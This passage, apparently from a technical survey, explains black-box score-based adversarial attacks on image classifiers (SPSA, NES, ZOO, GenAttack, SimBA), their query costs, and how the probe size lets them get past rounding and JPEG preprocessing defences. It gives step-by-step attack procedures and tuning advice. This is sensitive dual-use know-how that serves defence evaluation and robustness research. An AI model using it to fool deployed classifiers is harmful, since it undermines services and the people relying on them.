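For ImageNet this looks hopeless. With 256 directions the expected squared error is 588 times the squared length of the gradient, so an attacker who simply guessed zero everywhere would have a far smaller error. But much of that error is a matter of length, and the attacker chooses the step length anyway. What counts is the angle between the estimate and the gradient, or its cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. On average, the product ĝ·g is ‖g‖², and the squared length of the averaged estimate is (q + d − 1)/q times ‖g‖². This gives, approximately,

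cosine ≈ √( q / (q + d − 1) )

| Directions (q) | Queries per step | Squared error ÷ ‖g‖² | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 150,527 | 0.003 |
| 256 | 512 | 588 | 0.04 |
| 2,048 | 4,096 | 73.5 | 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 18.4 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 | 301,056 | 1.0 | 0.71 |

With the 301,056 queries in the last row, an attacker could instead change one input value at a time and get the gradient almost exactly. Random directions are therefore useful only when a poor estimate is enough.

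### Why a bad direction is good enough

A cosine of 0.04 corresponds to an angle of nearly 88 degrees, so almost all of the step is perpendicular to the gradient. However, the dot product of a single estimate (g·u)u with the gradient g is (g·u)², which cannot be negative. For a smooth loss and a small probe, a step against the estimate therefore never increases the loss to first order, whatever signs the attacker draws.

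The ℓ∞ budget helps even more. Suppose the attacker moves every value by the same small amount α, using only the signs of an estimate from 256 directions, and suppose all the slopes are equally steep. The estimate then has the right sign for about 51.6% of the 150,528 values, so about 4,950 more values move the right way than the wrong way. The step lowers the loss by 3.3% of the amount that a white-box step of the same size would.

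Each step uses fresh random signs, so the errors of different steps tend to cancel while the useful part adds up. If the gradient stayed the same for 300 such steps and there were no clipping at the edge of the budget, about 72% of the values would move in the correct direction overall. This estimate is optimistic because real gradients change as the image moves, though the changes should be modest within a budget as small as 2/255. An undefended network usually misclassifies the image long before every value has moved in the correct direction.

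This also explains why large images are less of an obstacle than one would expect from the cosine. The cosine falls as 1/√d, but a step that moves every value by α has an ℓ2 length of α√d. The two effects cancel, so the distance covered along the gradient depends on q but not on d. This cancellation is specific to ℓ∞ budgets, because a fixed ℓ2 budget doesn't allow longer steps on a larger image.

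### The SPSA attack

Uesato and colleagues turned this estimator into the attack that reduced JPEG's accuracy to 0%. SPSA is an older method for optimising noisy functions, which Spall introduced in 1992. As an attack on an image x₀ it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random image x within the budget around x₀.
2. Draw q lists of random signs.
3. For each list u, submit x + σu and x − σu, and compute both margin losses from the scores that come back.
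4. Form the estimate ĝ for each list and average all q of them.
5. Subtract α times the average from x.
6. Clip every value of x to within ε of x₀ and to the valid range for pixels.
7. Stop if the margin loss is low enough or the iterations have run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

Only x has to respect the budget. The images submitted in step 3 are measurements, and they may lie outside it.

The main experiments used 8,192 lists, a probe size of 0.01 and up to 100 iterations, with Adam in place of the plain update in step 5. The attack stopped once the margin fell below −5, well past the point of misclassification. At two queries per list, this allows about 1.6 million queries per image. Many attacks finished in fewer than ten iterations, but ten iterations still take about 164,000 queries. These settings were meant to find adversarial examples reliably, not with few queries. That is reasonable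 for testing a defence, but a service operator can learn little from the results about the fewest queries an attack would need.

### Signs, Gaussians and other directions

The mean of (g·u)u equals the gradient for any random u whose values are uncorrelated with one another and each have an average square of 1, so u does not have to be a list of signs.

NES uses Gaussian values, and arrives at the formula by another route. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, surround the image with a cloud of Gaussian noise and optimise the average loss over the cloud, instead of the loss at x. Call this average L_σ(x) = E[ L(x + σu) ]. Moving x moves the whole cloud, and differentiating the cloud's probability density gives

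∇L_σ(x) = E[ L(x + σu) · u ] / σ

If the attacker always draws u and −u together, this becomes the two-sided formula above. Because the derivation doesn't use the derivative of L, the estimate equals the gradient of the smoothed loss L_σ on average, at any probe size, even if L has jumps. The method is therefore a candidate for pipelines that round.

For a smooth loss, Gaussian directions have a higher expected squared error than sign directions, (d + 1)/q instead of (d − 1)/q, because their lengths vary. At d = 150,528, the difference is about one part in 75,000.

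Random gradient-free estimation, as the optimisation literature calls the general method, often uses a one-sided difference. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give this version as the estimator that score-based attacks widely use:

ĝ = [ L(x + σu) − L(x) ] · u / σ

One-sided differences reuse the query at x for every direction, so q directions need q + 1 queries instead of the 2q that two-sided differences need. The curvature term cancels in a two-sided difference but not in a one-sided one. It averages out over many directions, but with fewer it adds noise that grows with the probe size.

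Uesato and colleagues justify their choice of signs with a condition from Spall. The original form of SPSA divides the loss difference by each value of u instead of multiplying by it, which works only if 1/uᵢ has a finite mean and variance. Gaussian values do not meet this condition because they can be arbitrarily close to zero. Dividing by 0.001, for example, multiplies the loss difference by 1,000. Signs meet the condition because 1/uᵢ equals uᵢ when uᵢ is 1 or −1. NES multiplies by u, so the condition does not apply to it and is no reason to expect NES to do worse.

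ZOO picks one input value at random and estimates the slope along it. Multiplying that slope by d also gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, with the same expected squared error as a random direction, (d − 1)‖g‖².

### SPSA, NES and ZOO on the same network

Some of these attacks work better than others in practice. In an appendix, Uesato and colleagues ran all three on an undefended ResNet-50 that classified 75% of images correctly before any attack. They used 100 random ImageNet images, a perturbation budget of 2/255 and at most 300 iterations. The batch size is the number of finite differences per iteration. Each finite difference takes two queries, so the batch size determines the query limits in the table. The last three columns give the accuracy after each attack.

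| Batch size | Query limit per image | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 153,600 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 307,200 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 1,228,800 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 4,915,200 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The results of SPSA and NES never differ by more than one image in a hundred, as the error formulas predict. Uesato and colleagues also thought the exact choice of gradient-free method was relatively unimportant.

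ZOO performs poorly despite having the same squared error, and the ℓ∞ budget seems to be the main reason. At a batch size of 256, ZOO changes 256 values per iteration, nearly all of them in the right direction. SPSA changes all 150,528 values, and although almost half of them move in the wrong direction, those that move in the right direction outnumber them by thousands. Over 300 iterations, ZOO makes 76,800 changes, so at least about half the values in the image never change.

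The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZOO. ZOO ran without the coarse search and the other shortcuts used in its original ImageNet experiments, and it was designed to keep the ℓ2 norm small, not to work within an ℓ∞ limit. The table is good evidence that random directions beat random single values under an ℓ∞ limit, but much weaker evidence about the complete ZOO attack.

On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, all three attacks brought accuracy down to 0% in fewer than 32,768 queries.

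Batch size and the total number of queries both increase down the table, so it does not isolate the effect of batch size. Uesato and colleagues held the total number of queries constant by giving smaller batches more iterations. Small batches began finding adversarial examples sooner, but large batches found them more reliably in the end. An attacker who pays per query should probably start with small batches. Someone evaluating a defence should use large ones, because an attack that fails by chance would make the defence look stronger than it is.

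### How many queries NES needs

Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 queries per step, or 25 opposite pairs, in their targeted attack on Inception-v3. By the formula above, each estimate had a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or roughly 230 steps. Each step used the sign of the estimate and some momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next and so averages the estimates. The whole attack used about 2% of the queries that finite differences would need for a single full gradient. The perturbation budget of 0.05 was generous, over six times the one in the ResNet-50 comparison, but the attack also had to reach a particular class.

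The 2017 version of the work reports a mean of 24,780 queries, well above the median, for what appears to be the same experiment, with the same budget and the same 99.2% success rate. If it is the same experiment, a minority of images needed far more queries than the rest. A limit of 12,000 queries per user would stop about half of these attacks, and a limit of 25,000 would stop fewer, but still some.

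In the same paper, targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 took a mean of 4,910 queries. Attacks on Inception-v3 took only about five times as many, although its images have 87 times as many values. The two networks differ in many other ways, so the ratio is weak evidence that the ℓ∞ budget makes up for much of the error in the estimated gradient's direction.

Stricter requirements on the adversarial example sharply increase the number of queries needed. Ilyas and colleagues also looked for images that would keep fooling the classifier when rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction. This took a mean of 3.78 million queries over ten images, with the perturbation budget doubled to 0.1.

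Ilyas and colleagues describe NES as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO, but no head-to-head test supports that figure. They say they made no direct comparison because ZOO minimises an ℓ2 distance and runs for a fixed number of iterations. The 3.9 million queries for the bagel are over 300 times NES's median, but that was one image, chosen for its difficulty.

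### When the estimate is too poor

A direction only weakly aligned with the gradient is enough to attack an undefended network, because a small perturbation can greatly reduce the margin between the correct class's score and the next highest. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, removes much of this advantage for the attacker.

In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019) ran targeted attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet networks with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Against one network, DENOISE, 100 steps of white-box PGD reached the target class on 27.4% of images. SPSA reached it on 1.9% in the same number of steps, with a batch size of 4,096 and up to 819,200 queries per image. The two figures come from different sets of test images, but that is very unlikely to explain so wide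 a gap. DENOISE has a usable gradient, which PGD followed. SPSA followed an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.16 to that gradient, and 100 steps were too few to make up for the error.

On CIFAR-10, the gap between PGD and SPSA nearly disappears. Uesato and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and its accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA. Each image has only 3,072 values, so a batch of 8,192 gives an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.85.

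SPSA is therefore good for detecting gradient masking but poor for measuring robustness. Zoran and colleagues used it to check for masking. It did worse than PGD on every network, which they took as a sign that their own network did not mask gradients. They also warned that SPSA's results were not very informative about which network was the most robust. If PGD had been unavailable, as it is behind a rounding step, the 1.9% alone would have looked like excellent security.

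### NES and SPSA beside the attacks of 2026

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani and colleagues, 2026) puts the strongest score-based attacks at a few dozen queries per image, compared with thousands for label-only attacks. A few dozen queries would be enough for about one NES step at the settings of Ilyas and colleagues, or a small part of one SPSA step at the smallest batch size in the ResNet-50 comparison. According to Javeri and colleagues, early score-based attacks estimated gradients, while later ones mostly search, trying a change and keeping it if the loss falls.

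*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) reports results on Inception-v3 with the same perturbation limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. SimBA, a search attack from 2019, succeeded on 84.8% of images, with a median of 1,021 queries among its successes. Square Attack, another search method, succeeded on 99.6%. These attacks were untargeted, so we can't attribute all of the difference between SimBA's 1,021 queries and NES's 11,550 to the method.

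Papers also count attack budgets in different units, which makes such comparisons even harder. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026), which tests ways of choosing a target class during an attack, reports all its budgets in iterations. An iteration is one query in Square Attack and averages 1.4 to 1.5 queries in SimBA, but it can be 16,384 queries in SPSA.

The random-direction estimator is still in regular use, often as part of a larger method. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) runs NES inside an image generator, changing the generator's internal representation instead of the pixels, with a limit of 60 or 120 queries per step. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) uses the estimator against programs that read text from scanned pages, and notes that each step takes 2q queries regardless of page size. However, the estimate becomes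 less accurate as the page grows.

Other recent methods aim to use fewer queries. Plain SPSA and NES discard their measurements after every step, although the gradient at the next image is usually similar. Krone and colleagues instead store all results and train a small network on them to predict which changes will lower the margin. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer, their attack needed a median of 22.5% fewer queries than the best competitor. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) estimates curvature as well as the gradient. On handwritten digits, its method needed about a third as many iterations as the plain random-direction method, and even fewer when it reused old queries.

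*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) fits a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to all the queries near the current image. The model predicts the loss and its gradient, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The attacker chooses the next query to reduce the uncertainty about the gradient as much as possible, instead of drawing it at random. This took a mean of 216 queries on handwritten digits and 341 on CIFAR-10, where random search took 3,222. The perturbation budgets were very large, at 0.3 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the comparison did not include NES or SPSA. The largest of these attack problems had 1,024 values, under 1% of the 150,528 in an ImageNet image, so it is unclear whether the savings would hold at that size.

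## What gradient estimates see when preprocessing moves in steps

Rounding makes the gradient of the loss zero almost everywhere, so one might expect an estimate of that gradient to be zero too. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) take roughly this view in *GenAttack*, writing that attacks such as ZOO, AutoZOOM and the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues "cannot be directly applied" when the preprocessor is non-differentiable. Their results seem to support it. On ImageNet, ZOO succeeded on 8% of images with bit-depth reduction and 0% with JPEG compression, while their own evolutionary attack succeeded on about 90%.

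However, Uesato and colleagues had already produced a counterexample to this general claim when they used SPSA to reduce the JPEG pipeline's accuracy to 0% at a budget of 2/255. The most likely reason SPSA worked and ZOO failed is the difference in probe size.

### The gradient of an average

A true gradient describes an infinitely small neighbourhood of the image, whereas an estimated one compares queries that are always some distance apart, a difference Uesato and colleagues describe as qualitative. With Gaussian directions, the estimate approximates the gradient of the smoothed loss L_σ. This gradient exists even if L is a staircase, because slightly moving the cloud of images around x changes how much of the cloud lies past the edge of a step.

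With sign directions, the mean estimate for pixel i is the derivative of an average in which that pixel is spread evenly from xᵢ − σ to xᵢ + σ, while every other pixel is moved by either +σ or −σ. The argument also covers the one-sided estimator, because it has the same mean as the two-sided one. Label-only attacks also use the one-sided estimator, according to *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021).

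In the earlier example, 4-bit rounding turns a pixel value of 100 into 102, and the output drops to 85 below 93.5. Suppose we average the output over a window one step wide, from 91.5 to 108.5. Two seventeenths of the window rounds to 85 and the rest to 102, so the average is exactly 100. If the pixel is 101, the window moves up by one and the average is 101. The averaged staircase is a straight line with a slope of 1, the same as with no preprocessing.

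If the window is only 5 wide, from 97.5 to 102.5, preprocessing maps every value in it to 102. Moving the pixel from 100 to 101 doesn't change the average, so the slope is zero. The averaging argument guarantees that a gradient exists, but the gradient is useful only if the window is wide enough to reach a threshold.

This reverses the usual advice about probe size. According to *Prior Convictions* (2018), probe size governs the quality of a finite-difference estimate. Smaller probes are generally better for smooth losses, and the *ZOO* paper cites convergence results in which the estimation error vanishes as the probe size approaches zero. Behind a rounding step, shrinking the probe also brings the estimate closer to the true gradient, but that gradient is zero. The claim by Alzantot and colleagues therefore holds only for vanishingly small probes.

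Averaging seems to help much less when the gradient is already usable. Uesato and colleagues wondered whether larger probes might average out fine ripples in the loss of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For only 0.2% of the images, SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed.

### A small probe against 4-bit rounding

Suppose the classifier's loss is close to linear around the preprocessed image, with slope gᵢ for pixel i. Moving the submitted pixel from xᵢ − σ to xᵢ + σ changes the classifier's input by t(xᵢ + σ) − t(xᵢ − σ). With sign directions, the mean estimate for this pixel is then

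mean of ĝᵢ = wᵢ · gᵢ, where wᵢ = [ t(xᵢ + σ) − t(xᵢ − σ) ] / (2σ)

Without a preprocessor, every weight wᵢ is 1. With 4-bit rounding, the levels are 1/15, or about 0.067, apart on the scale from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.001, each pixel's values in the two queries differ by 0.002. For random pixel values, the chance that a rounding threshold lies between the two is 0.002/0.067, or about 3%. When one does, the rounded values differ by 0.067, so the weight is 0.067/0.002, or about 33. The other 97% of pixels have a weight of zero.

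The weights average 1, so nothing is lost over the image as a whole, but the estimate carries information on only about 3% of the pixels. More queries at the same image do not help with the rest, because each pixel's weight depends on its position and on σ, not on the random signs. Even unlimited queries would only measure the same 3% more precisely. If all the slopes are equally steep, the estimate's cosine with the classifier's own gradient cannot exceed √0.03, or about 0.17.

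With a realistic number of queries, rounding multiplies the cosine of the attacker's estimate by this factor of 0.17, so the attacker needs about 33 times as many queries to reach the same accuracy. For example, an estimate from 8,192 directions with rounding is about as good as one from 256 directions without it.

The problem is worse for a clean 8-bit photograph, because its pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 rather than randomly placed. The thresholds of 4-bit rounding lie at 8.5, 25.5, 42.5 and so on, so every pixel is at least half a level, or 0.00196, from the nearest one. A probe of 0.001 moves a pixel by only about a quarter of a level, so no pixel crosses a threshold. All the queries return identical scores, and the estimate is exactly zero no matter how many queries the attacker makes.

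| Probe size (σ) | In levels out of 255 | Randomly placed pixels that register | Weight on each | Clean 8-bit values that register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.3% | 333 | 0 of 17 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 3% | 33 | 0 of 17 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 30% | 3.3 | 6 of 17 |
| 0.0334 | 8.52 | 100% | about 1 | 17 of 17 |

SPSA avoids the worst case because it starts from a random image within the budget, which moves the pixel values off whole numbers. The noise in its estimates also helps, because even a pixel with a weight of zero gets a random value from the other pixels in each estimate and so drifts. After a few steps, different pixels are close to thresholds. ZOO measures each pixel's slope separately, so a pixel whose change does not register gets a slope of exactly zero.

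Gaussian directions work somewhat better than signs here, although the two are nearly equivalent on a smooth loss, because a Gaussian probe with σ = 0.001 occasionally moves a pixel by much more than 0.001. Pixels half a level from a threshold cross it in about 5% of draws, so NES gets some information about two in every 17 clean values. The next nearest values are almost six standard deviations from a threshold and in practice never cross it.

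### How large the probe should be

In the last row of the table, the probe is just over half a step. Every pixel registers with a weight of about 1, so the estimate behaves as though there were no rounding. The result is close to that of BPDA with the identity approximation, but the attacker doesn't need access to the classifier's internals or need to know that it rounds.

A probe this large makes the estimate less accurate on a curved loss, because the error of a two-sided difference grows with σ², which is about 1,100 times larger at 0.0334 than at 0.001. The estimate also describes the loss averaged over a wide neighbourhood, which can hide a small region of misclassified images.

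The other problem arises even if the loss is perfectly linear. With a budget of 2/255, a clean pixel can cross the threshold at 93.5 only if its value is 92, 93, 94 or 95. Pixels with the other 13 of every 17 values cannot cross a threshold, so their slopes are useless to the attacker. A probe of half a step still measures those slopes, which adds noise to the estimates for the pixels that can cross. Starting from a clean image, the half-step probe needs about four times as many queries as a probe of 2/255 to measure the useful slopes equally well.

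When the budget is smaller than half a step, a probe about as large as the budget is reasonable. It could be up to twice as large, since a pixel at the edge of its permitted range farthest from the threshold must be able to reach it. For larger budgets, a probe of half a step is enough. These rules follow from the linear approximation and ignore everything else about the network, so they are only starting points. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can do better.

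SPSA's probe size of 0.01 fits this advice if pixel values run from 0 to 1, where it equals 2.55/255, slightly more than the budget of 2/255. Uesato and colleagues list the value without a unit and state their budgets on the scale from 0 to 255. On that scale, a probe of 0.01 would be a hundredth of a level, or about 0.00004 on the scale from 0 to 1.

The released code does not specify the scale of the 0.01. CleverHans, the open-source library that contains the code, applies the 0.01 directly to whatever images the user supplies. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) leaves the preparation of the images to the user. Two other implementations do fix the scale. ARES expects images between 0 and 1 and uses 0.01 with a default budget of 4/255, and Torchattacks uses 0.01 with a budget of 8/255. Their programmers evidently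 took the 0.01 to be on a scale from 0 to 1, though they may just have copied the number.

The learning rate, which is also 0.01, is better evidence. Adam usually moves each pixel by no more than about the learning rate in one step. On a scale from 0 to 255, 100 steps would move a pixel by at most about one level, and the attacks that finished within ten steps would have moved it by at most about a tenth of a level. Such small changes are unlikely to have pushed the margin below −5 or defeated PixelDefend at a budget of 8/255, so a scale from 0 to 1 is much more plausible.

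The other libraries, CleverHans and Torchattacks, kept the probe size but use 128 samples per step by default, compared with 8,192 in the main experiments of Uesato and colleagues. Anyone who tests a preprocessor with these defaults runs a much weaker attack than the one that defeated JPEG.

A contributor reported in GitHub's *TensorFlow Implementation of SPSA seems to calculate gradient incorrectly* that the released code multiplied the whole gradient by the probe size, making it 100 times too small. The contributor then realised that this error should not matter, because Adam adapts to the size of the gradients it receives and should cancel any such overall factor. However, rescaling cannot recover a slope that the probe did not measure.

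### JPEG rounds frequencies

JPEG needs a separate calculation, because it rounds frequency coefficients and a pixel has no threshold of its own.

SPSA's probe changes each colour value in a pixel by 2.55 levels, with a separate random sign for each colour. The three changes partly cancel when JPEG combines them into brightness, so each pixel's brightness typically changes by 1.7 levels. The discrete cosine transform preserves the total squared size of a change, so each brightness coefficient also moves by about 1.7, up or down depending on the signs in the block.

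At JPEG quality 75, the entries of the standard brightness table run from 5 to 61. The flat pattern's entry is 8, so its thresholds are 8 apart. If its coefficient lies at a random point between them, the two opposite probes fall on different sides of a threshold about a third of the time. The finest checkerboard's entry is 50. In a smooth part of a photograph, its coefficient is close to zero, so the nearest threshold is about 25 away. This is nearly 15 times as far as a probe typically moves the coefficient, so probes almost never change its rounded value.

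The estimate therefore contains mostly coarse patterns and few fine ones. This suits the attacker, because compression would remove a fine pattern such as a faint checkerboard anyway. Changing a single pixel can still alter the coarse patterns, so compression rarely hides the change completely, as 4-bit rounding can.

Extra queries also help more with JPEG than with pixel rounding. With rounding, a sign probe always moved a pixel by exactly σ, so the same pixels crossed a rounding threshold every time. A JPEG coefficient moves by an amount that depends on all the signs in its block, so the amount varies from draw to draw. A coefficient slightly too far from its threshold to cross it in most draws will cross it in some, and a large batch includes those crossings. SPSA's 8,192 directions per step were therefore well suited to JPEG.

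Uesato and colleagues tested SPSA on only one of Guo and colleagues' preprocessors, JPEG. They argue that similar reasoning applies to the others. The calculation above supports this argument for bit-depth reduction, but it is not an experimental test.

### Queries that must be 8-bit images

Most experiments let the attacker submit fractional pixel values such as 100.255. An ordinary 8-bit file can hold only whole numbers, so uploading one in effect adds another preprocessor with steps of 1/255 of the pixel range, even if the service itself does no rounding.

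Papernot and colleagues note that some adversarial changes fool a model that accepts more precise numbers but are too small for an 8-bit image to record. *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019) warns that compression "or even just rounding" also readily erases the small changes that black-box attacks make at each query, and cites earlier experiments in which this made the attacks perform worse.

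How much is lost again depends on the probe size. From a clean image:

- A sign probe of 0.001 moves each value by a quarter of a level. Rounding restores the original image, and the attacker pays for the same answer again and again.
- A Gaussian probe with σ = 0.001 changes about 5% of the values by one level, and a different 5% each time. On a linear loss, the estimated slopes average 46% of their true size. All of them shrink by the same factor, so the average still points in the right direction.
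- A sign probe of 0.01 asks for 2.55 levels and gets 3. The estimate is about 18% too large everywhere, which makes no difference to an attack that uses only its sign or passes it to Adam.

The simplest remedy is to probe in whole levels. One level, about 0.0039, is the smallest sign probe that the format preserves in full when it is added to a clean image. The attacker can also round each query before sending it and compute the gradient estimate from the perturbation that remains after rounding.

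Rounding the final image can also undo the misclassification, because a pixel that the attack has moved by 0.4 of a level returns to its original value when the attacker saves the file. The attacker should therefore check the label of the saved image. Rounding cannot push the perturbation over a budget of a whole number of levels, such as 2/255.

### Why ZOO may have failed

Alzantot and colleagues ran targeted ZOO attacks on Inception-v3. Even without preprocessing, ZOO succeeded on only 18 of 100 images, with a median of 2.6 million queries per success. Bit-depth reduction lowered the success rate from 18% to 8%, which could be partly chance if they used a similar number of images. JPEG compression lowered it to 0%, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

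Alzantot and colleagues ran ZOO using its designers' code but do not state the probe size. Dong and colleagues used 0.0001 in their benchmark, about a fortieth of a level. If the probe here was similar, the calculations above roughly predict what happened. Starting from a clean 8-bit image behind 4-bit rounding, ZOO would measure a slope of zero for every value it tried, so Adam would never change the image. ZOO's coarse search would not help, because spreading a tiny change over more pixels does not move any single pixel further.

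Alzantot and colleagues write that "3 bits were reduced" in the real test, which could mean that 3 or 5 bits remained, but not 4. With 3 bits, every threshold is at least 0.07 of a level from a whole number, so a probe of 0.0001 would still cross none of them. With 5 bits, two thresholds lie within 0.02 of a level of the values 37 and 218, so the probe would cross a threshold only at pixels with those values. This might account for a few successes, as might resizing, which can leave pixel values between whole levels.

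With JPEG preprocessing, the probe would probably not reach the frequency transform. Standard encoders take 8-bit pixel values, so the program must first convert the image to whole levels. Rounding erases a probe of a fortieth of a level. If the program drops the fraction instead, even the smallest downward probe lowers a clean pixel by a full level, which would give ZOO a signal, but a badly exaggerated one.

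Neither group tested this explanation of ZOO's results by varying the probe size while keeping the preprocessor and the rest of the attack the same. SPSA's success against JPEG and ZOO's failure could also have other causes, since SPSA was untargeted, moved every pixel at once and started from a random image. A direct test would run ZOO against both preprocessors with probes of 0.0001 and 0.01. If the larger probe brought its success rate back towards 18%, the probe size would be the main cause. Alzantot and colleagues report no tests of NES or AutoZOOM against these preprocessors, so their evidence against gradient estimation comes from ZOO alone.

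## Evolutionary and random search

Search attacks do not use gradients. The attacker changes the image, submits it, and keeps the changed image as the new starting point if its margin loss is lower than the best so far. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another change. Evolutionary attacks do this with several images at once and combine the better ones.

### Comparison across flat regions and jumps

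A gradient estimator divides a difference in loss by the probe size, so it greatly exaggerates the slope when a small probe happens to push a pixel over a rounding threshold. A search method that only compares two losses avoids this error because it uses their order, not the size of the difference. Flat stretches between jumps do not affect the comparison either, as long as the two images lie on different steps of the loss.

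If preprocessing maps two candidate images to the same output, their losses tie and the attacker learns nothing from comparing them. Behind 4-bit rounding, a search that only moved a pixel from 100 to 99 or 101 would never make progress, because all three values round to the same level. Accepting ties would let the image drift until a pixel happened to round to a different level. Most of the attacks below reject ties and rely on large changes to avoid them.

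Descriptions of these attacks often omit this condition. Alzantot and colleagues present GenAttack as immune to gradient obfuscation because it is gradient-free. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) write that their method escapes gradient masking because it uses no local gradient information. Both attacks work where many gradient attacks fail, but the size of their changes to the image probably matters as much as their not using gradients.

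### How GenAttack breeds images

GenAttack is a targeted attack that keeps a population of six altered copies of the image:

1. Make six copies and add random noise within the perturbation budget to every value.
2. Submit all six and compute the fitness of each, which is log(probability of the target class) − log(total probability of all other classes).
3. Stop if the pipeline assigns the fittest image to the target class. Otherwise copy that image, the elite member, unchanged into the next generation, so that the best result so far is never lost.
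4. For each of the other five places, draw two parents at random, with better chances for fitter images. A softmax turns the fitness values into these chances.
5. Build a child by taking each noise value from one parent or the other (crossover).
6. Add small random amounts to some of the child's values (mutation) and clip them to the budget.
7. Return to step 2 with the new generation.

Suppose the noise has only four values, the budget is 10 levels out of 255, and the target is "great white shark". The numbers are invented:

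| Image | Noise, in levels | Target probability | Fitness | Chance as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6, −3, +9, −8 | 10% | −2.20 | 43% |
| B | −4, −7, +2, +5 | 5% | −2.94 | 21% |
| C | +8, +1, −6, −2 | 4% | −3.18 | 16% |
| D | −9, +4, +3, −5 | 2% | −3.89 | 8% |
| E | −8, +4, +2, −5 | 2% | −3.89 | 8% |
| F | −2, +9, −7, +6 | 1% | −4.60 | 4% |

Image A survives as the elite member. If the attack draws A and B as parents, their chances are 43 to 21, so each of the child's values comes from A with about 68% probability. The child might take its second value from B and the rest from A, which gives +6, −7, +9, −8. Mutation then lowers the first value by 2 and raises the third by 3, to 12, which the clipping step cuts back to 10. The child is now +4, −7, +10, −8. If the pipeline gives it a target probability of 13%, its fitness is −1.90 and it replaces A as the elite member.

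(The paper's printed formula for crossover divides raw fitness values. When both are negative this favours the weaker parent, so the example uses the selection chances, which fit the accompanying text better.)

D and E have different noise but the same fitness, as would happen if rounding turned them into the same image. If all six members tied, each would be equally likely to become a parent, and mutation would keep changing the five children. The population can therefore move across a flat region while its elite member stays the same.

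An input to Inception-v3 has 268,203 values, far too many for six images to explore. On ImageNet, GenAttack therefore evolves the noise on a 96 × 96 grid, which is 27,648 values in three colours, and enlarges it by bilinear resizing, so that each pixel's noise is a weighted average of the nearest grid values. It also reduces mutation when progress stops. If n is the number of times the elite member has gone 100 generations without improving, then

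mutation rate = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ)

mutation range = max(0.15, 0.4 × 0.9ⁿ) × ε

The mutation rate is the probability that a value mutates, and the mutation range is the most it can change. Without the grid and the decay, the attack still succeeded on every image tested, but the median number of queries rose from 11,081 to 97,493. The population is small because evaluating each member takes a query. In a trial on 20 images, larger populations needed fewer generations but more queries in total.

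### GenAttack's results on ImageNet

Alzantot and colleagues allowed up to a million queries per image and gave each image a random target class. The first two rows below come from the same 100 images, and the medians include only successful attacks.

| Pipeline | ε | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.05 | 100% | 11,081 |
| Inception-v3 with ensemble adversarial training | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 |
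| Inception-v3 behind bit-depth reduction | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| Inception-v3 behind JPEG, quality 75 | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |

With the query budget unchanged, bit-depth reduction raised the attack's median query count by 47% and protected about one image in twenty. On CIFAR-10, where the attack evolved full-size noise, the median rose more, from 804 queries to 2,796.

GenAttack's JPEG result is much harder to interpret, because the attack used three times the original perturbation budget, about 38 levels out of 255, and still needed more than twice as many queries as it did without preprocessing. JPEG would have held up better at the original budget, but the paper gives no figure for that. SPSA reduced accuracy to 0% at 2/255, which is stronger evidence against JPEG as a defence, although SPSA had the easier task of causing any misclassification. GenAttack also reached 70% success on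 CIFAR-10 against total variation minimisation by repeating each query to average out the randomness.

GenAttack may have succeeded where ZOO failed because it makes larger changes. Its mutations start at up to 5 levels and never shrink below a range of about 2, far above ZOO's probable probe size. Without preprocessing, evolution had little or no advantage over NES. Alzantot and colleagues reported that NES needed a median of 14,737 queries on the same network and budget, which would mean GenAttack needed 25% fewer queries. NES's designers reported 11,550, which would reduce the difference to 4%.

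### One direction at a time

Chuan Guo, who led the 2017 work on preprocessing defences, later helped design one of the simplest search attacks. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, call it SimBA. The attacker fixes a set of directions that are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. In the plainest version, each direction is a single colour value of a single pixel. The attack then repeats three steps:

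1. Pick a direction that it has not used yet and add 0.2 along it. Keep the change if the probability of the true class falls.
2. If it does not fall, subtract 0.2 instead, and keep that change if the probability falls.
3. If neither change helps, discard the direction.

Because the directions are perpendicular, the ℓ2 distance after T accepted steps is 0.2√T, by the Pythagorean theorem. The distance is 2 after 100 accepted steps and 4 after 400. The attack has no ℓ∞ limit, and in the pixel version each accepted step changes a single value by 51 levels.

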